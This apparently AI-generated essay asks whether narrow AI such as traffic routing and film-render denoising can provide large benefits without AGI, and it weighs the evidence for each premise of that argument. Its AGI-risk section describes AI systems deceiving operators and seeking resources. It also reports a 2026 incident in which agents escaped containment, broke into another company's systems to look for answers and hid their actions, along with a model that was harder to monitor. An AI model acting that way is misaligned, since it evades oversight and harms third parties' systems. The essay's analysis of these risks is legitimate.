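# Narrow AI applications with large benefits and the case for separating them from AGI risk

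## Narrow AI, general AI and the argument for separating them

Narrow AI is software built for one task or a small family of related tasks, such as finding the fastest route through traffic or removing noise from a computer-generated film frame. It cannot take on other work unless engineers redesign or retrain it. Most of the AI in daily use before ChatGPT appeared in November 2022 was narrow, and some of it is very valuable. Drivers rely on navigation services with live traffic, and film studios rely on computer-generated imagery. Several writers and campaigners therefore make the separation argument, which is that society can pursue the benefits of AI through narrow systems without building general systems that might escape human control.

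The argument depends on a few terms that people often use loosely. General-purpose AI is a single model that handles many unrelated tasks. The most familiar examples are the large language models of 2026, which learn from vast amounts of text and now also work with images and software. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds people across most cognitive tasks, and superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best people at nearly all of them. The philosopher Nick Bostrom used "superintelligence" in much this sense in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, as Brundage recounted in *Taking superintelligence seriously* (2015).

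AGI has never had one agreed meaning. Mark Gubrud used the term in a 1997 article on military technology for systems that would rival the human brain in complexity and speed. *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (Morris et al., 2023) compares nine definitions, including Gubrud's. Shane Legg and Ben Goertzel used the term for a machine that can do the cognitive tasks people can typically do. OpenAI's charter refers to "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work", which adds autonomy and economic value as criteria. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) requires the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult and scores systems against that standard from 0% to 100%. A system could meet one of these definitions and not another, so an announcement that AGI has arrived means little unless the speaker says which definition they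 are using.

### Range, skill and autonomy

Stockfish, a free chess program, plays better than any human but can do nothing else. A route planner can compare more roads in a second than a person with a map could in a day, but it can only plan routes. Both programs are highly skilled and have almost no range. The language models of 2023 were close to the reverse, since they would attempt nearly any written question but did much of the work poorly.

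In 2023, Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind turned this observation into a grid. One axis is performance, which they measured against adults who already have the relevant skill (for English writing, people fluent in English). The other is generality, the range of tasks on which a system reaches a given level of performance. Their placements of systems on the grid were approximate and reflect the field as of September 2023.

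| Performance | Narrow systems | General systems in 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Emerging: about the level of an unskilled person, or somewhat better | SHRDLU and other simple rule-based programs | ChatGPT, Bard, Llama 2 |
| Competent: at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri, Alexa | none |
| Expert: at least the 90th percentile | Grammarly, the image generator DALL-E 2 | none |
| Exceptional: at least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue, AlphaGo | none |
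| Superhuman: better than everyone | Stockfish, AlphaZero, AlphaFold | none (this cell is superintelligence) |

A general system's row depended on its minimum performance over most tasks. ChatGPT could write a short essay at the competent level, but it was weaker at mathematics and factual accuracy, so it went in the top row. General systems have improved a great deal since then. The narrow column still supports the case for separation, because AlphaFold predicts the three-dimensional shape of proteins better than the world's top scientists even though it can't do other kinds of tasks. If high skill always required a wide range of abilities, the best possible route planner would have to be an AGI, and the argument for separation would fail.

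The grid has only two columns, and Kasirzadeh and Gabriel criticized Morris and colleagues for treating generality as all-or-nothing, according to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a compendium of ways to measure AI systems. Their own paper, *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025), proposes five levels of generality, graded by how many tasks a system masters and how much those tasks differ. The criticism seems right, and it complicates any proposal to permit narrow AI and forbid the rest, because a graded scale has no natural gap between the two and someone has to choose a cut-off and defend it. Better measurement may help with that choice. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) argues that existing tests cover only part of human cognition and lack robust comparisons with people, and it builds on the 2023 levels with a taxonomy of the human cognitive abilities that an AGI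 should match.

Autonomy is separate from range and skill. A tool computes and displays an answer and leaves the action to a person. A navigation screen, for example, shows a turn, and the driver decides whether to make it. An agent chooses and carries out actions towards a goal over many steps. Morris and colleagues described six degrees of autonomy, from no AI to a fully autonomous agent, and noted that a developer could build an AGI and still choose not to let it act alone. They also rated a fully self-driving car, which acts for itself, as narrow AI at the exceptional or superhuman level. A narrow system is therefore not necessarily a tool, although many of the best-known ones are.

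### Whether language models count as narrow

Researchers disagree about whether language models are narrow AI, general AI or something in between. Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig argued in 2023 that the leading language models were already AGIs because they had generality, the property that counts. Morris and colleagues replied that generality must come with adequate performance, so a model that can attempt mathematics but is not reliably correct is not yet general enough.

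Rehak (2025), in *AI Narrative Breakdown*, took the opposite view. He classed every existing AI system, including language models, as domain-specific and called "general purpose" a "greatly misleading marketing term". He argued that a language model always returns some response to a prompt, but that in many cases the response is fabricated or empty, and a person needs a good deal of knowledge of the context to judge whether it is useful. This objection concerns how well a model performs rather than the range of tasks it can attempt, and a model can be general without being reliable. The objection is also dated, because the models of late 2026 are far more reliable than the ones Rehak's examples came from.

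A proposal from 2026 moves the boundary somewhere else. Kriuk (2026), in *Artificial Adaptive Intelligence*, defines narrowness by who does the adapting. A system is narrow if, whenever circumstances change and its behaviour has to change with them, a human makes the change from outside. An image classifier that engineers must retrain for a new kind of photograph is narrow on this definition. So is a language model that somebody must prompt afresh, train further on new examples or connect to a new set of documents. Kriuk accordingly describes the large pretrained models behind today's chatbots as mostly narrow, and treats narrowness as a matter of degree that is independent of capability. To put a number on the degree, Kriuk proposes an "adaptivity index":

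α = (1 − h / h_max) × ρ

Here h is the average number of settings that people must choose by hand to apply the system to a task, h_max is the number for a specialist system tuned entirely by hand, and ρ is the system's performance as a fraction of the specialist's. Suppose the specialist needs 50 settings, and the system being tested needs 5 and performs 95% as well. Its index is (1 − 5/50) × 0.95, or 0.855. A system that needs all 50 settings scores zero, however well it performs.

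The index reflects the hidden labour behind AI products, but it is a poor guide to danger. One of Kriuk's examples of an adaptive system is a solver for partial differential equations that chooses its own step size, which would score well even though it poses no threat. A language model with access to a company's computers might still depend on people for its prompts and further training, and would then count as mostly narrow. A policy of "narrow AI only", in Kriuk's sense, could therefore allow the systems that its supporters want to stop.

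In *Artificial Superintelligence* (2016), Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, offered a simpler test that suits the purpose better. He counts a system as domain-specific if nobody can switch it to another domain without redesigning it. Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, cannot learn to sort mail from demonstrations, whereas an average person can become a cook, a driver or a babysitter with some teaching. By this test, a single model that drafts contracts and lays out circuit boards is general-purpose AI, not narrow AI. Whether it is also AGI depends on how well it performs across domains.

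### AGI risk, and where general AI stands in December 2026

AGI risk is the danger that a highly capable general system escapes human control, with catastrophic results. Goals are hard to specify, so developers may train a system towards something slightly different from what they want. Money, computing power and freedom from interruption help with almost any goal, so a system that plans well across many domains may seek them, and may deceive its operators where deception helps. Operators can switch off a weak system that behaves like this, but may not be able to switch off one that outperforms them at persuasion, programming and strategy, particularly if it can also improve its own design. Morris and colleagues expected most concerns of this kind to emerge at the exceptional and superhuman levels of general AI. They thought the risks of narrow systems and weaker general ones would come more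 from human actions such as misuse.

When Yampolskiy and Bostrom wrote their books, this argument concerned machines that nobody knew how to build. General-purpose models now work as agents. On 3 September 2026 OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, which operates software directly instead of advising a person on what to click. In a demonstration it formatted a legal contract and built a three-dimensional game while searching for food and booking a tennis court, according to Fried (2026), in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports scores of 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems, and 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use. Astra took roughly 40 minutes per OSWorld task, while OpenAI's previous model took about 75 minutes and scored 65.7%.

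OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told reporters that people might come to see Astra as the arrival of AGI, and that he personally believed the company had reached it. Horne (2026) points out in *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra, and one founder thinks AGI is here* that OpenAI does not officially make that claim. Definitions of AGI differ so much that it is easier to establish what Astra can do than whether it qualifies. Astra is the first model that OpenAI has rated "critical" for cybersecurity, meaning it can potentially find and exploit unknown weaknesses in well-protected systems without step-by-step human guidance. According to Fried, OpenAI also acknowledged that Astra was harder to monitor in evaluations of whether it could evade oversight.

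Loss of control is also no longer purely hypothetical, at least on a small scale. During a safety exercise that OpenAI disclosed in July 2026, more than a thousand of its agents escaped containment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company, to look for answers to their assignment. They tried to hide what they were doing, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI*. OpenAI then built a test based on the incident. Its previous model, without production safeguards, went beyond the authorised target in 48% of cases, and Astra did so in none. This is good evidence that developers can train one known kind of overreach out of a model, but weaker evidence that they can prevent kinds nobody has yet thought to test.

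On the day of Astra's release, Senator Bernie Sanders announced legislation to permanently ban superintelligence and renewed his call for a pause in advanced AI development. The separation argument has changed as a result. A decade ago, doing without AGI meant giving up nothing that anyone could point to, but in December 2026 it means holding back systems that are close at hand and, on some definitions, products already on sale.

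### Five premises and two conclusions

Yampolskiy made an early statement of the argument in *Artificial Superintelligence* (2015), which also contains his test for domain-specific systems. He wrote that people can get "most conceivable benefits from domain expert AI without any need for AGI". He has kept to this position. In April, the interview programme Triggernometry (2026) introduced him as urging a turn to narrow AI before general superintelligence becomes uncontrollable.

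*Book Review* (2019), an essay on the weblog Slate Star Codex about Eric Drexler's *Reframing Superintelligence*, set out the case that even superintelligent AI could take the form of many separate services. It argued that Google Translate and the Go program AlphaGo were separate systems and that there was no reason to write one program to do both jobs. Each service would map inputs to outputs in its own domain, without the human-like goals that an independent agent would need. This has been a poor forecast of what companies would build, since the leading products of 2026 are single models that do many jobs, but whether companies could build separate services instead remains an open question.

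The forum post *We don't need AGI for an amazing future* states the same thesis in its title. A comment on the post compares AGI to stem cells, which can become any tissue but are especially prone to turning cancerous, so the body commits most of them early to one specialised role. The analogy can also be used against separation, because every specialised cell descends from a stem cell. If good narrow systems likewise had to be derived from general ones, separating the two would be much harder.

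Set out in full, the argument has five premises:

1. Narrow systems bring large benefits.
2. Narrow systems lack what makes AGI dangerous. Holden Karnofsky's case for tools over agents, and Anthony Aguirre's for watching autonomy, generality and intelligence in combination, are two accounts of what that is.
3. Engineers can build narrow systems, and go on improving them, without general ones.
4. Whatever people forgo by not having AGI is worth forgoing for the safety gained.
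5. Governments can draw a line between the two kinds of system, in legal definitions that work, and enforce it.

These premises can support two conclusions of very different strength. The modest conclusion is that the benefits of existing narrow AI are not in themselves a reason to build AGI. It answers a common argument in which people cite navigation apps or medical imaging as proof that AI is good and infer that companies should press on towards AGI. This conclusion needs only the first three premises. The first establishes the benefits. The second is needed because, if a route planner were as dangerous as an AGI, anyone who accepted the planner would already have accepted that danger. The third is needed because, if only general systems could produce better route planners, wanting better route planners would be a reason to build general systems.

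The modest conclusion does not imply that anyone should stop developing AGI. A person can agree that traffic apps do not justify AGI and still want AGI for other reasons, such as faster cures for disease. The strong conclusion, that society should build narrow AI and refrain from AGI, at least for now, requires all five premises.

Premise 4 compares the benefits that only AGI would bring with the reduction in the chance of catastrophe, multiplied by how bad the catastrophe would be. The words "at least for now" make the premise easier to satisfy, because a delay gives up only the benefits that would have arrived during it and any that then come too late for the people who needed them. People who agree on every fact about narrow AI can still disagree about this premise if one puts the chance of catastrophe at 20% and the other at 0.2%.

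Any ban would rest on premise 5, that a society can act on its judgement about what would be best. Without this premise, only developers who volunteer will hold back, and the less cautious ones will carry on. Yampolskiy, a leading advocate of narrow AI, has called relinquishing or delaying AGI desirable but has doubted that anyone could put it into practice.

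## Traffic routing: how it works and what it is worth

Navigation with live traffic is a good test of the first premise, that narrow systems bring large benefits. Researchers have studied it in several ways, but Google owns much of the best data, and many of the published figures come from the company. A navigation service estimates the speed of traffic on each road, predicts how those speeds will change during the trip, and searches the road network for the fastest route.

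### From phone locations to a route

Traffic routing services use the locations of phones to estimate how fast traffic is moving. A phone that covers 100 metres in 12 seconds is moving at 30 km/h, and if most phones on a 60 km/h road are moving at that speed, traffic there is slow. One phone is weak evidence, because its owner may be on a bicycle or looking for a parking space, so a service needs to average over many. Waze, Google Maps and Apple Maps also combine their users' locations with other traffic data, according to an essay on Waze from urbanNext.

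The service uses the speeds to calculate a travel time for every stretch of road, and can then look for the fastest route. Suppose someone is driving from home to an office. The motorway takes 5 minutes to a junction and 10 more to the office. A back road takes 9 minutes to a village and 9 more to the office. A lane between the junction and the village takes 3 minutes. Then a crash raises the time on the motorway stretch after the junction from 10 minutes to 25.

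| Route | Before the crash | After the crash |
|---|---|---|
| Home, junction, office | 15 minutes | 30 minutes |
| Home, village, office | 18 minutes | 18 minutes |
| Home, junction, village, office | 17 minutes | 17 minutes |

A person can compare three routes by eye, but a city has far too many to list. The standard solution is a method that the Dutch computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra published in 1959. It works outwards from the start, always settling the travel time to the nearest remaining place next. After the crash, the junction is 5 minutes from home and the village is 9 minutes away by the back road. The junction is nearer, so the search settles its time at 5 minutes and follows the roads that lead out of it. The office is now 30 minutes from home by the motorway (5 + 25), and the village is 8 minutes from home by the lane (5 + 3), which beats the back road. The village is the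 nearest place left, and going through it puts the office 17 minutes from home (8 + 9). That beats 30, so the service sends the driver down the lane.

This search involves no machine learning. It returns the fastest route if the travel times are right for the moment when the driver reaches each road. Suppose a second driver is 45 minutes away from the same junction, and crashes like this one usually clear within half an hour. By the time this driver gets there, the motorway stretch may be back to 11 minutes, against 12 by the lane and the village. The second driver should stay on the motorway, even though traffic on it is at a standstill now. Routing services use machine learning to make predictions of this kind.

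### Google's travel-time model of 2021

By 2021 Google was using a neural network to predict the estimated time of arrival (ETA), the travel time that a navigation service gives for a route. *ETA Prediction with Graph Neural Networks in Google Maps* (Derrow-Pinion, She and colleagues, 2021) describes how it worked. Roads were divided into segments, on average 50 to 100 metres long, and about 20 connected segments at a time were joined into a "supersegment", a stretch of one or two kilometres along a common route. About a million supersegments covered the most common routes, including most freeways and major roads. Simpler models handled quieter streets.

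For each segment, the network received the length, the class of road and the average speed in each of the last 17 two-minute windows. It also received the usual speeds for that time of day and day of the week, averaged over 17 weeks. A graph neural network suits this data because it can use the connections between segments. It represents each segment as a list of numbers and repeatedly updates each list using the lists of the neighbouring segments, so a queue on one segment affects the predictions for the segments around it. It keeps another list for the whole supersegment and computes the travel time from that. During training, Google compared the predictions with real vehicles' travel times and adjusted the network to reduce the error.

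Google's earlier production models had used linear regression, a much simpler statistical method, on each segment separately and then added up the results. Because errors can accumulate when 20 predictions are added together, the new model predicted the time for the whole supersegment at once.

Google trained a separate model for each region and each of five horizons: now, and 10, 20, 30 and 60 minutes ahead. A route usually crosses several supersegments, so the service had to work out when the driver would reach each one. If the first takes 8 minutes, the driver will enter the second between the first two horizons. If the models predict that crossing the second will take 5 minutes for a vehicle entering it now and 6 minutes for one entering in 10 minutes, the service goes four-fifths of the way from 5 to 6 and uses 5.8 minutes. The driver will then enter the third after 13.8 minutes, and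 the calculation repeats. Computing new predictions for every request would have been too slow, so Google kept them in a shared table and refreshed it at short intervals. Its engineers found no measurable loss of accuracy even when the predictions were two minutes old.

The separate horizons are useful because current speeds soon become a poor guide to travel time. On New York data, estimates based only on current speeds had a typical error of 42 seconds per supersegment for a vehicle entering it immediately, but 70 seconds for one entering an hour later. The neural network's errors were 37 and 47 seconds.

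According to Derrow-Pinion and colleagues, most of whom worked at Google or its AI laboratory DeepMind, the new system cut the number of bad ETAs by more than 40% in cities such as Sydney. A bad ETA is one that misses the actual travel time by more than a threshold. They did not specify the threshold, so the figure can't be converted into minutes saved. The graph structure, which represents how road segments connect, seems to have contributed little. In a week of live tests in January 2021, the typical error over a whole trip in New York was 118.6 seconds for the graph network, 119.8 seconds for a neural network that ignored those connections, and 130.1 seconds for estimates that added up current speeds. Most of the improvement over current speeds therefore came from learning from past trips.

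This is narrow AI in a strict sense. The model outputs a travel time, and Google trained separate versions even for different regions.

### What people would want in return for giving up maps

Most people pay nothing for navigation apps, so the benefit to users barely shows up in gross domestic product, which counts what people buy. Economists can instead ask how much money people would need to be offered to give up a service. Brynjolfsson, Collis and Eggers (2019), in *Using massive online choice experiments to measure changes in well-being*, put this question to US internet users in 2016 and 2017. Each respondent accepted or refused a single offer, such as $1,000 to give up all digital maps for a year. The researchers varied the sum from person to person and estimated the amount at which half would accept.

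For digital maps, that amount was $3,648 a year in 2017, with a 95% confidence interval from $2,687 to $5,051. It was $2,693 in 2016, but the two years' intervals overlap, so the rise may be partly noise. Only search engines ($17,530) and email ($8,414) were higher. Video services such as YouTube and Netflix came to $1,173.

Nobody in this survey gave up maps or received money, and people can be careless with hypothetical sums. An economics blogger discussing an earlier version of the research in Marginal Revolution's *The value of Facebook and other digital services* (2018) found the figure for search engines hard to believe. The blogger also put the personal value of digital maps at close to zero, mostly because of not knowing how to use them. Church notes in *How much are search engines worth to you?* that the survey left out the roughly 11% of Americans who did not use the internet, and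 that the researchers themselves consider their estimates fairly coarse.

*GDP-B*, by Brynjolfsson, Diewert and colleagues, reports a smaller test with real consequences, in which 426 participants at a Dutch university chose between keeping a service and accepting €1 to €500 to give it up for a month. The researchers carried out a decision for one in every fifty participants and told everyone that they would check app usage on the phones of those selected. The median value placed on maps was €59.16 a month, with a confidence interval from about €45 to €78. Over twelve months that comes to about €710, or roughly $800, less than a quarter of the survey figure.

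The real stakes probably explain some of the gap, but the participants and time periods also differed. Students at a Dutch university may depend on maps less than Americans who drive for work, and a year without maps may not be exactly twelve times as bad as a month. The laboratory figure is safer to use, and it is still a large sum for a free service. It supports the first premise, but both figures cover everything a digital map does, from finding a restaurant to giving walking directions, so live traffic prediction accounts for only part of the value.

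### Savings in time, fuel and car trips

Travel-time studies give some idea of how large that part is. *Quantifying the sustainability impact of Google Maps*, by Arora, Cabannes and colleagues at Google Research, simulated traffic in Salt Lake City on a day in December 2020. The simulation covered 45,000 road segments and between 82,500 and 137,000 trips an hour. In the baseline run, vehicles followed routes taken from the location histories of Google users who had opted in. In the second run, the team picked vehicles at random, in proportion to the share of drivers who used Google Maps, and gave each the fastest route in current traffic. The team compared the selected vehicles across the two runs.

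On average, these vehicles saved 6.5% of their travel time and 1.7% of their CO2 emissions. Vehicles whose route changed saved 12.5% and 3.4%. These figures may be too low because the pandemic had reduced traffic, the simulation did not let the service change a route once the driver had set off, and some of the baseline drivers may already have been following an app. However, simulated trip times at the evening peak typically differed from observed times by about 25%, which is a large error compared with a saving of 6.5%. The savings cover only the vehicles that received routes, and the team did not report whether other drivers gained or lost.

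A 6.5% saving on a ten-minute drive is 39 seconds. As a rough estimate, someone who makes two such drives a day on 250 days a year would save a little over five hours. If maps provided nothing else, the survey value of $3,648 a year would make each hour saved worth more than $600, and even the Dutch survey figure would make it worth about €130. Hardly anyone values their time that highly, so most of the value of maps must come from other benefits, presumably reaching unfamiliar places without getting lost and knowing when one will arrive.

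Google Maps can suggest a route that uses less fuel than the fastest one when the extra driving time is small. Arora and Kuznetsov (2025), in Google's *Introducing Mobility AI*, estimate that this has avoided 2.9 million tonnes of emissions in the United States, equivalent to taking about 650,000 cars off the road for a year. According to Google's *Driving a Sustainable Future* (2025), 45 million people in Brazil took a fuel-efficient route in September 2025 and together saved 2.1 million litres of fuel. That is about 47 millilitres, or three tablespoons, per person for the month. Google calculated the total, rather than measuring it directly, by subtracting the predicted fuel use of the chosen routes from that of the fastest ones. Google says that no independent third party has verified the data.

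Google also estimates that in the same month its suggestions moved more than 188,000 trips in Brazil from driving to walking or public transport. It counts a trip as moved when someone asks for driving directions, sees the alternative and starts navigation for it. Some of those people might have walked or taken public transport anyway.

Better evidence on public transport comes from *Navigating Change* (Jerch, La Nauze and Peng, 2026), a study of 128 transit systems. Google Maps added real-time tracking of public transport at different dates in different places, so the economists could study how ridership changed as the feature spread. Three years after it arrived, ridership per person was 14% higher. Commuting surveys followed the same pattern and showed people switching from cars, and there were signs that air quality had improved. The effect was largest in the most complicated transit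 systems. Real-time tracking in other navigation apps had much smaller effects.

A 14% rise is large and should be treated with some caution, because transit agencies that release their data early may also be improving their service in other ways. Earlier research was mixed. A summary from TRB, the US Transportation Research Board, reports that riders in Seattle said they made more trips once they had real-time information, while studies in Tampa and Atlanta found no substantial change. But the Tampa and Atlanta studies did not consider completely new riders, so they would have missed anyone who started taking the bus because of the information. Ridership totals, like those in the study of 128 systems, include these people.

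The transit result is good evidence that Google Maps is valuable but weaker evidence that AI is, because showing where a bus is takes far less machine learning than forecasting traffic an hour ahead. Some of the benefit that people credit to narrow AI in navigation comes from good data and a well-designed screen.

### How good advice to each driver can slow everyone

All the routing described so far, including the fuel-efficient kind, optimizes the route of one vehicle at a time. But each car that joins a busy road slows the cars behind it, and a search for one driver's fastest route ignores that delay. The German mathematician Dietrich Braess showed in 1968 that this can have perverse results. In the textbook version of his example, 4,000 drivers travel from the same start to the same finish, through either town A or town B.

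- The road from the start to A is narrow. It takes as many minutes as there are drivers on it, divided by 100.
- The road from A to the finish is wide and always takes 45 minutes.
- The road from the start to B is also wide and takes 45 minutes.
- The road from B to the finish is narrow, with the same formula as the road from the start to A.

The drivers split evenly, because if one route had more traffic it would be slower and some drivers would switch. With 2,000 drivers on each route, a trip takes 2,000/100 + 45 = 65 minutes.

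Now the authorities open a shortcut from A to B that takes no time to drive. The first driver to try it uses both narrow roads and arrives in about 40 minutes, so others follow. A narrow road takes at most 40 minutes, even with all 4,000 drivers on it, and a wide road always takes 45, so every driver is better off choosing the narrow roads whatever the others do. Everyone ends up going from the start to A, over the shortcut to B and on to the finish, which takes 40 + 0 + 40 = 80 minutes, 15 minutes longer than before the shortcut opened. No driver can save time by switching alone, since either of the old routes would now take 85 minutes.

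Braess's example assumes that every driver knows about the shortcut, but such knowledge was scarce before navigation apps. The urbanNext essay describes a father who taught his two children his hard-learned ways round traffic, and the value of that knowledge collapsed when Waze made it common. To extend the example to cover unequal knowledge, suppose that only drivers with an app know about the shortcut and always take it, while the others still split evenly between the two old routes.

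| Share of drivers with the app | Trip with the app | Trip without it | Average trip |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | – | 65 minutes | 65 minutes |
| 10% | 44 minutes | 67 minutes | 64.7 minutes |
| 25% | 50 minutes | 70 minutes | 65 minutes |
| 50% | 60 minutes | 75 minutes | 67.5 minutes |
| 100% | 80 minutes | – | 80 minutes |

When few drivers have the app, the average trip gets slightly shorter. Once more than a quarter have it, the average trip is longer than if nobody did. Yet drivers with the app always arrive sooner than drivers without it, so each driver has a reason to install it. The table also shows a weakness in studies that look only at app users. At 50% adoption, such a study would find that users save 5 minutes compared with before the app, although the average trip has become 2.5 minutes longer. The Salt Lake City team calculated its savings this way, so its figures cannot show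 whether the city behaves like Braess's network.

Cornacchia, Pedreschi and colleagues (2024), in *The Traffic Concentration Effects of Urban Navigation Services*, looked for effects of this kind in simulations of Florence, Milan and Rome. They estimated morning rush-hour trips from the GPS records of private cars and requested routes for those trips from Google Maps, Bing Maps, Mapbox and three versions of TomTom, one of them designed to save fuel. For each service, they raised the share of cars that followed its advice from 0% to 100% in steps of ten points. The remaining cars took the simulator's fastest route with random deviations, to imitate drivers who know the city imperfectly. They ran each combination ten times, with different cars following the advice.

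With every service, high adoption pushed traffic onto fewer roads. When all cars followed the advice, the number of road segments in use fell by 12–14% in Florence, 4–7% in Milan and 10–14% in Rome. Traffic moved to motorways and main roads, which make up only about 6% of the network. Their share of emissions rose from 18% to 36% in Florence and from 10% to 26% in Milan. People who live beside those roads would breathe more exhaust even if the city's total emissions fell.

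The effect on total emissions depended on the city, the service and the amount of traffic. In light traffic, navigation usually cut emissions, by 2–5% per vehicle in Florence and 7–11% in Milan at full adoption. In heavy traffic, the benefit often peaked before every car used the service. Emissions in Florence were lowest when 70–80% of cars followed the advice. In Rome, the best adoption rate ranged from 20% for Bing Maps to 70% for TomTom's fuel-saving version, and the average saving at those rates was only about 3%. At higher rates, four of the six services raised Rome's emissions above their level without navigation, by 0.5% for TomTom's fastest-route version, 2.2% for Google Maps, 4.6% for Mapbox and 9.1% for Bing Maps. Milan was the exception, since Google Maps and the TomTom services still cut emissions there by 19–22% when every car used them.

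Cornacchia and colleagues offer a plausible explanation for the differences. In Florence the services steered cars towards a main road with spare capacity, whereas in Rome they sent more cars to already crowded roads. An experiment on an artificial grid of streets fits this account. When all the cars travelled between the same two points, emissions kept falling as adoption rose, even though the cars used fewer roads. The benefit levelled off only when the researchers added a second stream of traffic that crossed the first, so concentrating cars on fewer roads does harm when it makes streams of traffic obstruct each other.

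An important limitation of the simulations is that they used routes based on typical traffic instead of live conditions. The researchers requested routes for future dates because live advice would have reflected accidents and roadworks that the simulation did not contain. But a service with live traffic data can detect a jam forming on a road it often recommends and send later drivers another way, which the simulated services could not do. The simulations may therefore have overstated how much traffic would be concentrated in practice. Cornacchia and colleagues instead expect continual adjustment between drivers and services to increase the concentration. The simulations cannot resolve this disagreement, but they do show that a saving for each user does not guarantee a saving for the city.

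### Routing for the whole network

In Braess's example, a central planner could minimize the average travel time by sending 500 of the 4,000 drivers over the shortcut. Those drivers would arrive in 45 minutes, while the other 3,500 would take the old routes and need 67.5. The average would be 64.7 minutes, compared with 80 when everyone follows the advice that is best for them. But each of the 3,500 could save more than 20 minutes by switching to the shortcut, and an app that hid it from them would risk losing them to a rival. Cornacchia and colleagues assumed that commercial services do not attempt this kind of coordination, because they can neither enforce nor predict what drivers will do.

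Partial coordination may be enough to save drivers time. In *Understanding congested travel in urban areas*, Çolak, Lima and González modelled a central routing scheme that gave varying weight to the good of all drivers, and found that a moderate weight already saved a significant amount of time overall. Google has since tried something similar on real roads, in a six-month experiment in ten large US cities. Google researchers and their collaborators published the experiment in *Nature Cities*, and Arora and Kreidieh (2026) describe it in *The power of collaboration*. In each city, the team selected roughly 100 road segments with regular congestion. On alternate days, Google Maps steered drivers away from those segments whenever another route would take about the same time. On the other days, it used its normal rules.

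Alternating the days for a whole city avoids a bias that would have arisen in a more ordinary trial, with the new routes given to randomly chosen drivers. The roads those drivers left would have become clearer for the comparison group, so the difference between the groups would have understated the effect of Google's new routes.

The new rules changed the recommended route on under 2% of trips. Speeds on the selected segments rose by around 2%, and fuel consumption there fell by 0.5–1.0%. Across all the roads that gained or lost traffic, speeds rose by about 0.35%, or 0.5% during the busiest hours. A 0.35% increase saves about 6 seconds for a driver who spends 30 minutes on these roads. Google estimates that the change could cut emissions by thousands of tonnes per city per year, and drivers who do not use the app also benefit.

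These results come from Google's own researchers, but the experiment measured real traffic, so it is stronger evidence than any of the simulations. It shows that the usual advice to individual drivers leaves some room for improvement, and that a service can achieve part of that improvement without sending people on long detours. It did not test whether a city is better off with navigation apps than without them, because Google Maps was running on both kinds of day.

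Google made a modest change to its route search, increasing the penalty on certain busy segments so that the search found other routes. The method does not need a general-purpose model, which supports the third premise, that engineers can go on improving narrow systems without general ones.

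## Computer-generated film imagery: how it works and what it is worth

Film studios use three kinds of software that people often lump together as AI. Conventional computer graphics follows rules that programmers have written for how light, cloth, water and fire behave. Learned components are trained on examples to do single jobs within that process, such as cleaning up a grainy picture. Video generators are trained on large amounts of video and produce new footage from text or images, without a digital model of the scene. The distinction matters for the first premise because a spectacular film is evidence for the value of narrow AI only if AI was used to make it.

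*Avatar: Fire and Ash*, which won the Academy Award for visual effects in March 2026, combined conventional computer graphics with machine learning. *Powering a VFX Oscar winner* (2026), a befores & afters article sponsored by the chip maker AMD, describes both. The effects studio, Wētā FX, made the fire with a program that simulates burning from the fuel and oxygen an artist specifies. For the characters' skin, it used a neural network trained on a curated set of examples, so it didn't have to run a full physical simulation. The director, James Cameron, denies that the film used generative AI, according to Laughing Place's *You CAN Spell "Avatar" Without AI*. But he says in VFX Voice's *The Burning Ambition of Avatar* that his team will probably reconsider its methods for any sequels because of the technology.

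### Rendering with random light paths

Rendering means computing a picture from a digital description of objects, materials, lights and a camera. Film studios now mostly do it by path tracing, which follows light backwards. For each pixel, the program sends a ray from the camera into the scene. When the ray hits a surface, the program picks a random direction for the bounce, favouring directions in which that material reflects strongly. It repeats this until the path reaches a light or would add too little light to matter. The light that comes back along the path is one sample of the pixel's colour.

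A single path gives a poor estimate of a pixel's true colour. Suppose half of the possible paths from a pixel reach a lamp and the other half end in darkness. The pixel should be mid-grey, with a brightness of 0.5, but any single path gives either 1 or 0. The average of *n* paths typically misses the right value by 0.5/√*n*. With 100 paths the typical error is 0.05, and with 400 it is 0.025. Halving the noise takes four times as many paths, and cutting it to a tenth takes a hundred times as many. Neighbouring pixels miss by different amounts, so an unfinished render looks grainy.

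A 90-minute film at 24 frames a second has 129,600 frames, and a high-definition frame has about 2.1 million pixels.

| Samples per pixel | Light paths per frame | Light paths for the film | Noise compared with 4,096 samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4,096 | 8.5 billion | 1,100 trillion | same |
| 1,024 | 2.1 billion | 275 trillion | 2 times |
| 256 | 530 million | 69 trillion | 4 times |
| 64 | 130 million | 17 trillion | 8 times |

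Cutting the number of samples sixteenfold, from 4,096 to 256, leaves four times as much noise. A studio can do this only if it has another way to remove the noise.

The saving matters because rendering a big film takes an enormous amount of computing time. Wētā used about 1.25 billion processor hours to render the final shots of *Fire and Ash*, an average of roughly 400,000 for each of its 3,132 shots. A single shot in the previous film took 13.6 million processor-thread hours, according to Wētā FX's *Our work on Avatar*.

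### Teaching a network to remove the grain

The simplest way to remove grain is to average each pixel with its neighbours, but this also blurs edges, hair and texture. A good denoiser has to average only the pixels that belong together. Researchers first used machine learning for this in 2015, according to *Nonlinear Noise2Noise for Efficient Monte Carlo Denoiser Training* (2025). Many later denoisers follow the design in *Kernel-Predicting Convolutional Networks for Denoising Monte Carlo Renderings* (Bako, Vogels and colleagues, 2017).

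Their network examines the 21-by-21 square of pixels around each pixel and gives every pixel in the square a weight. The weights are positive and add up to 1. The new colour is the weighted average:

new colour of *p* = Σ *w*(*p*, *q*) × *c*(*q*)

Here *c*(*q*) is the noisy colour of a pixel *q* in the square, and *w*(*p*, *q*) is the weight that the network gives it. For example, a pixel on the edge of a white cup might have a brightness of only 0.2 because of noise. Two neighbours on the cup have brightnesses of 0.8 and 0.9, and a third, on the dark table behind, has 0.1. A plain average of the four is 0.5, which blurs the cup into the table. Weights of 0.2, 0.4, 0.4 and 0 give 0.72, which is close to the brightness of the cup.

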